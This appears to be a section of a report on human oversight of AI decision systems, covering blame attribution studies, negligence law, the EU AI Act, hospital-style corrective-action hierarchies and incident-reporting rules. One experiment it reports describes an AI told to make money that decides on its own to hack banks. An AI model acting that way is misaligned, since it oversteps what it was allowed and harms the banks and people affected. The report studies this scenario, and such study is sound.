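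A similar pattern appears in office work. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 participants, who read about a two-member team that made a harmful mistake while processing bank loans. The story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human. This was apparently because they saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. The studies were not preregistered and all involved bank loans, but the effect appeared in all four.

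Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes caused by either a human driver or a machine, and they blamed the machine more. Each person judged only one kind of driver. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) notes that the comparison matters, since an earlier study by Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when it shared the driving with a human and both made a mistake. People may hold a machine to a high standard when it acts alone but still blame the human when one is involved.

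Blame also depends on what each party did. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack into banks. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether human or AI. People might therefore put less blame on an overseer who only failed to stop an action, but the scenario did not include an overseer. The 2026 experiments use new scenarios, so they extend the driving studies but do not directly replicate them.

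Overseers' sense of responsibility depends on whether they had a choice. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 participants each faced ten emergencies, and the software let them choose from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants without a choice did not hold the developer any more responsible than the others did. The researchers warn that designers might add a meaningless second option to keep overseers feeling responsible.

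### Does closer involvement blur responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues claim that organisations face an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If a human only approves the final output, the human's contribution is easy to identify, but the machine's work is one large black box. If the machine consults the human repeatedly, each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which splits the black box into smaller ones. But it then becomes hard to tell whose contribution mattered most, as with the system they proposed for SCHUFA.

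Even when investigators can fully explain a decision from the log, they may be unable to single out the reviewer or the system as the one whose mistake made the difference. Suppose a benefits system recommends stopping a payment if either the earnings record or the bank statement suggests that the applicant has a job. It asks the reviewer whether the earnings record is current, and she wrongly says yes. It also mistakes a gift on the bank statement for wages. If investigators rerun the case and correct only her answer, or only the system's reading of the bank statement, the system still recommends a stop, because either mistake was enough by itself.

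But removing the questions would not clarify who is responsible. If the system made both mistakes where the reviewer could not see them and she approved the result, the record would contain one human decision and less evidence of the machine's mistakes. She would then look like the obvious person to blame. What Chiodo and colleagues describe as clear attribution can therefore be a moral crumple zone.

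A detailed log can also make responsibility easier to assign. If the reviewer's answer had been the only error, a single rerun with that answer corrected would have shown that it changed the outcome. With 20 yes-or-no questions, investigators could test each answer separately in 20 reruns, although testing every combination would take more than a million. Reruns are less useful when a different answer would have led the system to ask different questions, because nobody knows how the reviewer would have answered them. The trade-off is therefore real in some cases, but "unavoidable" is too strong. Chiodo and colleagues argue for the trade-off in theory and have not measured it.

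When nobody can tell how far the overseer or the machine was responsible for a failure, one suggestion is to borrow from British asbestos law. Some workers had developed a deadly cancer after exposure at several workplaces, and nobody could establish which employer's asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made employers liable in proportion to the exposure for which each was responsible. The same principle could stop a company from escaping liability just because its machine and its overseer had both contributed. It would be harder to apply, though, because a court can count years of exposure, and there is no obvious equivalent for an exchange between a reviewer and a program.

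### The overseer's legal position

Under negligence law, people are at fault if they cause harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided. Recklessness is more serious and means deliberately taking an unjustifiable risk. The reasonable person resembles the colleague in the substitution test, but following common practice is not a complete defence, because a court can find the practice itself unreasonable. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not supplying working radios, although most other owners did not supply them either.

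Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the Hand formula to AI. Under the formula, a party is negligent for not taking a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose three more reviewers would cost the benefits office 900 euros a day and prevent two wrong decisions a day, each of which costs an applicant 1,000 euros. The office would be negligent not to hire them, because 900 euros is less than the 2,000 euros of harm they would prevent.

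The reviewer's position is different because she cannot fit ten hours of checks into six, however careful she is. But she could easily tell the manager that a check takes four minutes. If she knew that and kept quiet, a lawyer for the applicant might argue that her silence was negligent, even though leaving the letter unopened was not.

Htin considers a harder case, in which a hospital uses an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. The burden of verifying its findings would be practically infinite, so the formula would clear the doctor, but Htin fears that courts will infer from the harm that somebody must have been careless. He proposes that the organisation using the tool have a duty to give overseers a workable task, and that the tool's developer be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard. Overseers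 can't yet rely on either proposal in court.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Chiodo and colleagues quote it, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. If an overseer could not realistically have intervened, that is evidence against the design, but it does not by itself show that she broke the law. Htin's warning that regulators who demand impossible oversight are "effectively mandating a breach of duty" therefore applies more to the companies than to the overseer. The organisation using the system also has a duty under the Act to support its overseers, so a benefits office that allows 2.4 minutes for a four-minute check would have trouble blaming its reviewers alone.

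Article 14 is less clear about how much the overseer must be able to do. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a human who can only let the machine continue or stop it does not provide effective oversight. But Article 14 mentions a stop button as one means of intervention, so their reading goes further than the text. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act gives no evidence for its assumption that oversight will work, and that it leaves standards bodies to define what meaningful oversight requires. Article 14 also does not specify who compensates the man whose payments stopped. He would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, and a court would have to decide what the reviewer could reasonably have done in the two minutes she spent on his case.

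## What is done with the finding: corrective actions and incident reports

However a court might divide liability for the man's stopped payments, the benefits office still has to prevent the next wrong stop. Its investigators have labelled the cause, but the obvious remedy for a label is often weak, such as a course for a training cause or a new rule for a procedural one. If reviewers did not know that the earnings data can be out of date, the office could teach them, but they would then have to remember the lesson. It would be more reliable to have the software withhold its recommendation whenever the file contains a newer document from an employer.

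Hospitals have been choosing between such remedies for decades, and they tend to choose training. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) evaluated investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals. When a panel traced an incident to staff behaviour, it generally recommended discussing the case at a meeting, re-educating the people involved or holding a one-off training session. In one case, unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist contributed to a wrong dose of an antibiotic. The panel did not explain what had been unclear. It recommended telling other staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, which did not change how the three roles communicated.

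### The action hierarchy

The usual guide to a remedy's strength in health care is the action hierarchy in the National Patient Safety Foundation's manual *RCA2* ("root cause analysis and action", 2015). It ranks a remedy higher the less the remedy relies on people remembering to do something correctly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, developed the hierarchy in 2001 from a ranking that other industries had long used to protect workers.

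| Strength | Hospital examples | Equivalent at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks | A reminder to open every document |
| Intermediate | Checklists, extra staff at busy times, fewer distractions, practice in a simulator | A checklist of documents, or three more reviewers |
| Strong | Tubes that fit only the right connector, simpler processes, devices tested with their users | Software that rejects a stop until the reviewer enters the date of the newest employer document |

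The National Patient Safety Foundation wants every investigation to produce at least one strong or intermediate action. It accepts that training and new policies are often necessary, but considers them unlikely to be enough alone. Retraining the person who made the error doesn't prevent colleagues in the same position from making it, and the effect of training everyone fades as staff leave or forget.

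The most common form of human oversight of AI, in which a reviewer confirms or overturns a system's recommendation, is a double check, which the manual ranks as a weak safeguard. In the manual's example of a double check, one person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation. In its example of redundancy, an intermediate action, two nurses calculate the dose independently. By this ranking, an office that responds to a missed error by adding a second reviewer of the same recommendation has added another weak safeguard. Asking the reviewer to decide before she sees the recommendation would be closer to redundancy.

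Some of the boundaries between levels are hard to defend. A computer alert about drug interactions counts as intermediate because it is a software improvement, while an audible alarm counts as weak because it is a warning. Adding staff at busy times is intermediate, but having leaders "ensure staffing and workload are balanced" is strong. An investigator could make a report look better by rewording some remedies so that they rank a level higher.

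### What investigators recommend

Several teams have counted how often investigations recommend each kind of action. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospital investigations and extracted 4,579 recommendations. Training was the most common, at 27 percent, and 14 percent were too vague to classify, including 280 that consisted of the words "provide counseling".

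*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) classified 39 recommendations from England's national body for investigating patient safety.

| Count | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
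|---|---|---|---|
| Lea and colleagues, 3,262 recommendations that fitted the hierarchy | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| Bowditch and colleagues, 1,314 classifications | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues, 39 recommendations | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The small share of strong actions is the most consistent result. The split between intermediate and weak actions depends partly on the coding rules. Bowditch and colleagues counted a review of an existing policy as intermediate, although a new policy counts as weak in the original hierarchy. Changing those 250 classifications to weak would raise the share of weak actions in their study from 43 to about 62 percent, close to the figure from Lea and colleagues.

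The Australian investigations also show how the causes identified shape the corrective actions. Almost every report stated that it took a systems approach, yet 47 percent of the classified contributing factors concerned the people involved, and 32 reports identified only factors of this kind. The median report listed two factors. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with research on aviation, where human-factors experts found 15 or 16 per incident.

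Better analysis doesn't guarantee stronger remedies, however. The English investigators work for an independent body, specialise in investigation and draw on models such as AcciMap, but none of their 39 recommendations was strong. In focus groups, they told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened recommendations because the organisations receiving them called the originals unachievable. One person at those organisations complained, "You haven't demonstrated the business case for it", and another described "drowning" in recommendations from different bodies. The investigators cannot compel anyone. A national body may also have good reason to recommend a policy and expect hospitals to turn it into something stronger, so rating its recommendations by the hierarchy may be too harsh.

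A group of hospitals in Toronto tried to improve the recommendations directly. Its review meetings had typically left five or ten minutes for them. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, Weatherby and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group allotted 30 minutes, gave meeting leaders a list of prompts, and asked them to classify each recommendation during the meeting. The share of recommendations that aimed to change the system rather than people's behaviour rose from 16 to 30 percent. Part of the rise may have been temporary, and staff probably did not classify every recommendation consistently. Still, the benefits office could copy the longer discussion at almost no cost.

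### Whether strong actions prevent recurrence

The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from outside health care. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015. Engineering controls, such as machine guards, reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Training was ineffective without other measures. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and no control on a reviewer's judgment works exactly like a machine guard. The finding about workers' decisions applies more easily to human oversight. Protection depends less on a reviewer's decision if letters wait until she releases them than if they go out unless she presses "suspend".

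In health care, Lea and colleagues found minimal empirical support for the hierarchies, and none of the 11 studies they reviewed fully reported whether incidents recurred. In one study, local managers rated 84 percent of 277 implemented actions "better" or "much better", but they were judging changes in their own hospitals.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 investigations at one American hospital over eight years. Training made up 20 percent of the proposed solutions and reminders of existing policy another 15 percent. Surgical teams kept leaving objects inside patients, although the hospital investigated every case. After one team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators attributed the incident to human error, concluded that the counting policy was "effective as written" and proposed to re-emphasise it.

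Kellogg and colleagues think such incidents recurred because the solutions were weak. That is plausible, but they did not compare the hospital with one that chose strong solutions. The hospital also performed about 35,000 operations a year, so a few objects might have been left behind under almost any policy.

Two reviews of root cause analysis in healthcare seem to disagree about its effect on recurrence. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) found ten studies from Veterans Affairs hospitals, all reporting improvement after the recommended changes. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research from many countries and concluded that the method is useful for identifying causes "but not for implementing effective measures to prevent their recurrence".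 TapRooT, a company that sells a rival method, quotes this passage on its page *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?*

The ten positive studies looked back at earlier events and measured success in different ways. Hospitals also tend to act after a bad run, which often ends by itself, so any later improvement may have little to do with the remedy. Remedies for rare harms are even harder to judge. If an office causes a certain serious harm once every two years on average, it has about a 60 percent chance of causing none in the next year even if it changes nothing.

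### A weak and a strong remedy for each category

The next table applies the hierarchy to the six categories at the benefits office. The remedies are illustrations, and nobody has tested them there.

| Cause | Weak remedy | Strong remedy | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Tell the reviewer to be more careful | Software that assigns cases only to reviewers who pass a regular test on old files | Planted errors that each reviewer misses |
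| Training | Repeat the course | Software that compares the earnings data with newer documents, so reviewers need not know about the flaw | Wrong stops caused by out-of-date earnings data |
| Workload | Ask reviewers to concentrate | Software that releases recommendations only as fast as reviewers can check them | Planted errors missed per hour of the shift, and applicants' waiting time |
| Procedural | Circulate a new rule | A shorter check, built into the steps for approving a stop | Wrong stops that get through the new check |
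| Technical | Add a warning to the screen | A new screen, chosen after tests with reviewers | Letters missed on the old and new screens |
| Authority | Remind reviewers that they may suspend a batch | A suspend control that works without a manager's approval | Time from the alert to the last letter sent, in a drill |

All six strong remedies change the software, whatever the cause of the failure. An office that automatically sends training findings to its training department will therefore rarely get a strong remedy for them. The office may also need the supplier's cooperation to change the software. An office should find out why a course didn't work before repeating it, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* advises.

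A strong remedy can also do more damage if it is wrong. Reviewers can ignore a bad memo, but not software that refuses to release a payment. Lea and colleagues found that the research gave little consideration to harm that recommendations themselves might cause. The office could try the software on a few reviewers first and count both the correct decisions it delays and the wrong ones it prevents.

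### Measuring whether the remedy worked

The National Patient Safety Foundation distinguishes process measures, which show that people carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show that it helped. Suppose a hospital introduces technology to get staff to clean their hands. The process measure might be 95 percent compliance across 100 patient encounters observed over a week, and the outcome measure might be a 20 percent fall in infections passed on by staff. The Foundation also wants each action to have one named person responsible for it, not a committee, and a date for checking the result.

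The benefits office needs both kinds of measure. Its software might show perfect compliance, with reviewers entering a document date before every stop, but they might be typing any date the software accepts. To learn whether reviewers are catching more errors, the office needs canaries, the files with planted errors.

The office also needs to plant enough errors to distinguish a real improvement from chance. If reviewers miss 10 of 30 planted errors before the change and 6 of 30 afterwards, the difference could easily be chance. If they miss 100 of 300 before and 60 of 300 afterwards, the miss rate has fallen by 13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 20. The two periods should have similar queues, because reviewers may miss fewer errors in a quiet month even if the remedy had no effect. The office should also plant some correct recommendations that look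 suspicious, because reviewers can catch every error by overturning every recommendation.

### What companies must report

Organisations must also report some findings externally. The EU has separate reporting arrangements for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, a signatory's report on a serious incident must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis.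 The European Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The deadlines depend on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them for these models:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
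- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A reliable root cause analysis takes more than two days. In July, Anthropic explained its incidents as a mainly operational failure, but it later revised that diagnosis. An authority that had counted the July explanation would have recorded the earlier diagnosis. Statistics on causes should therefore use final reports, and authorities should keep the earlier versions to show how often diagnoses change.

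Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. This arrangement is awkward for oversight failures because the provider does not employ the overseer. If a benefits office uses the system, for example, the office has the rosters and case targets, while the provider has the software logs and an interest in blaming the overseer.

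The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. At the time, it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those dates alone do not show whether the reporting duty is also delayed, because it is separate from the requirements for how providers build and document their systems.

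American state laws require less information about causes. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, calls for reports of critical safety incidents to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required the first three. Developers can explain the cause in the description, but neither list of requirements includes it.

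### Recording an oversight failure

An incident report form can let a company describe an oversight failure without making such failures easy to count. Under the EU's code for general-purpose models, a company could describe a missed alert in the chain of events or the root cause analysis. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* says that the draft template for high-risk systems has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. A provider could mention the overseer in its account of the incident. But to count the incidents that involved an overworked overseer, somebody would have to read and code all the accounts, and coders might not agree on how to classify them.

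The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, comes closer in one respect. One of its sets of labels, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records whether a system acted alone, acted under a human who could override it, or needed a human to act. These labels can show that somebody was in a position to intervene, but not whether that person noticed the problem, had time to respond or had a working stop control. Another set covers the AI system's technical failures. The scheme that Ezell and colleagues propose for AI agents would also omit these details about the person, since all its factors concern the agent.

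Without a separate field for oversight failures, statistics will tend to attribute the whole failure to the AI system. Suppose an authority receives 100 reports in which an AI system made an error, and in 60 of them an overseer had the case and missed the error. If the form records only which part of the AI system failed, the authority will count 100 AI failures and no oversight failures. It might then demand more accurate systems and never look at staffing. A form that offers "human error" as an alternative to "system error" would be little better, because the person filling it in would have to choose one even when both had occurred.

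Three short questions would preserve most of the information:

1. Was anyone assigned to oversee the system?
2. If so, did that person fail to see the problem, fail to act, or act too late?
3. Which of the six causes contributed, and what is the evidence?

The third question should allow several answers, as well as "not investigated". Otherwise, an empty box for workload could mean that investigators ruled it out or that they never checked it. Shared definitions would matter too. The European Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's common reporting framework. If one country classifies an alarm that did not sound as an AI failure and another classifies it as an oversight failure, adding their totals would not give a meaningful count of either.

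### Why the counts are not frequencies

Even with perfect forms, the reports would be an unrepresentative sample of oversight failures. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about some failures than others. Suppose 1,000 oversight failures occur in a year, 800 from workload and 200 from technical causes. Each workload failure harms one applicant, and the press covers 1 percent of these failures. A broken stop control can let a system send hundreds of wrong letters, so the press covers 20 percent of the technical failures. The database would contain 8 workload cases and 40 technical ones. Technical causes would make up 83 percent of the records but only 20 percent of the failures.

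Voluntary reports have a similar problem, because people choose whether to file them. Lea and colleagues cite research showing that hospital reporting systems detect only a minority of incidents. A rise in reports may mean that more is going wrong, or that staff are less afraid of the kind of prosecution Dekker describes.

Mandatory reporting removes some of this choice but covers only serious incidents. The case of the man whose payment stopped might not meet the threshold, and it certainly would not if a reviewer had caught the error in time. An authority could therefore receive ten reports of missed errors without knowing whether overseers had caught 20 others or 20,000. To work out how often oversight fails, it would need the number of decisions overseers reviewed and an estimate of how many were wrong.
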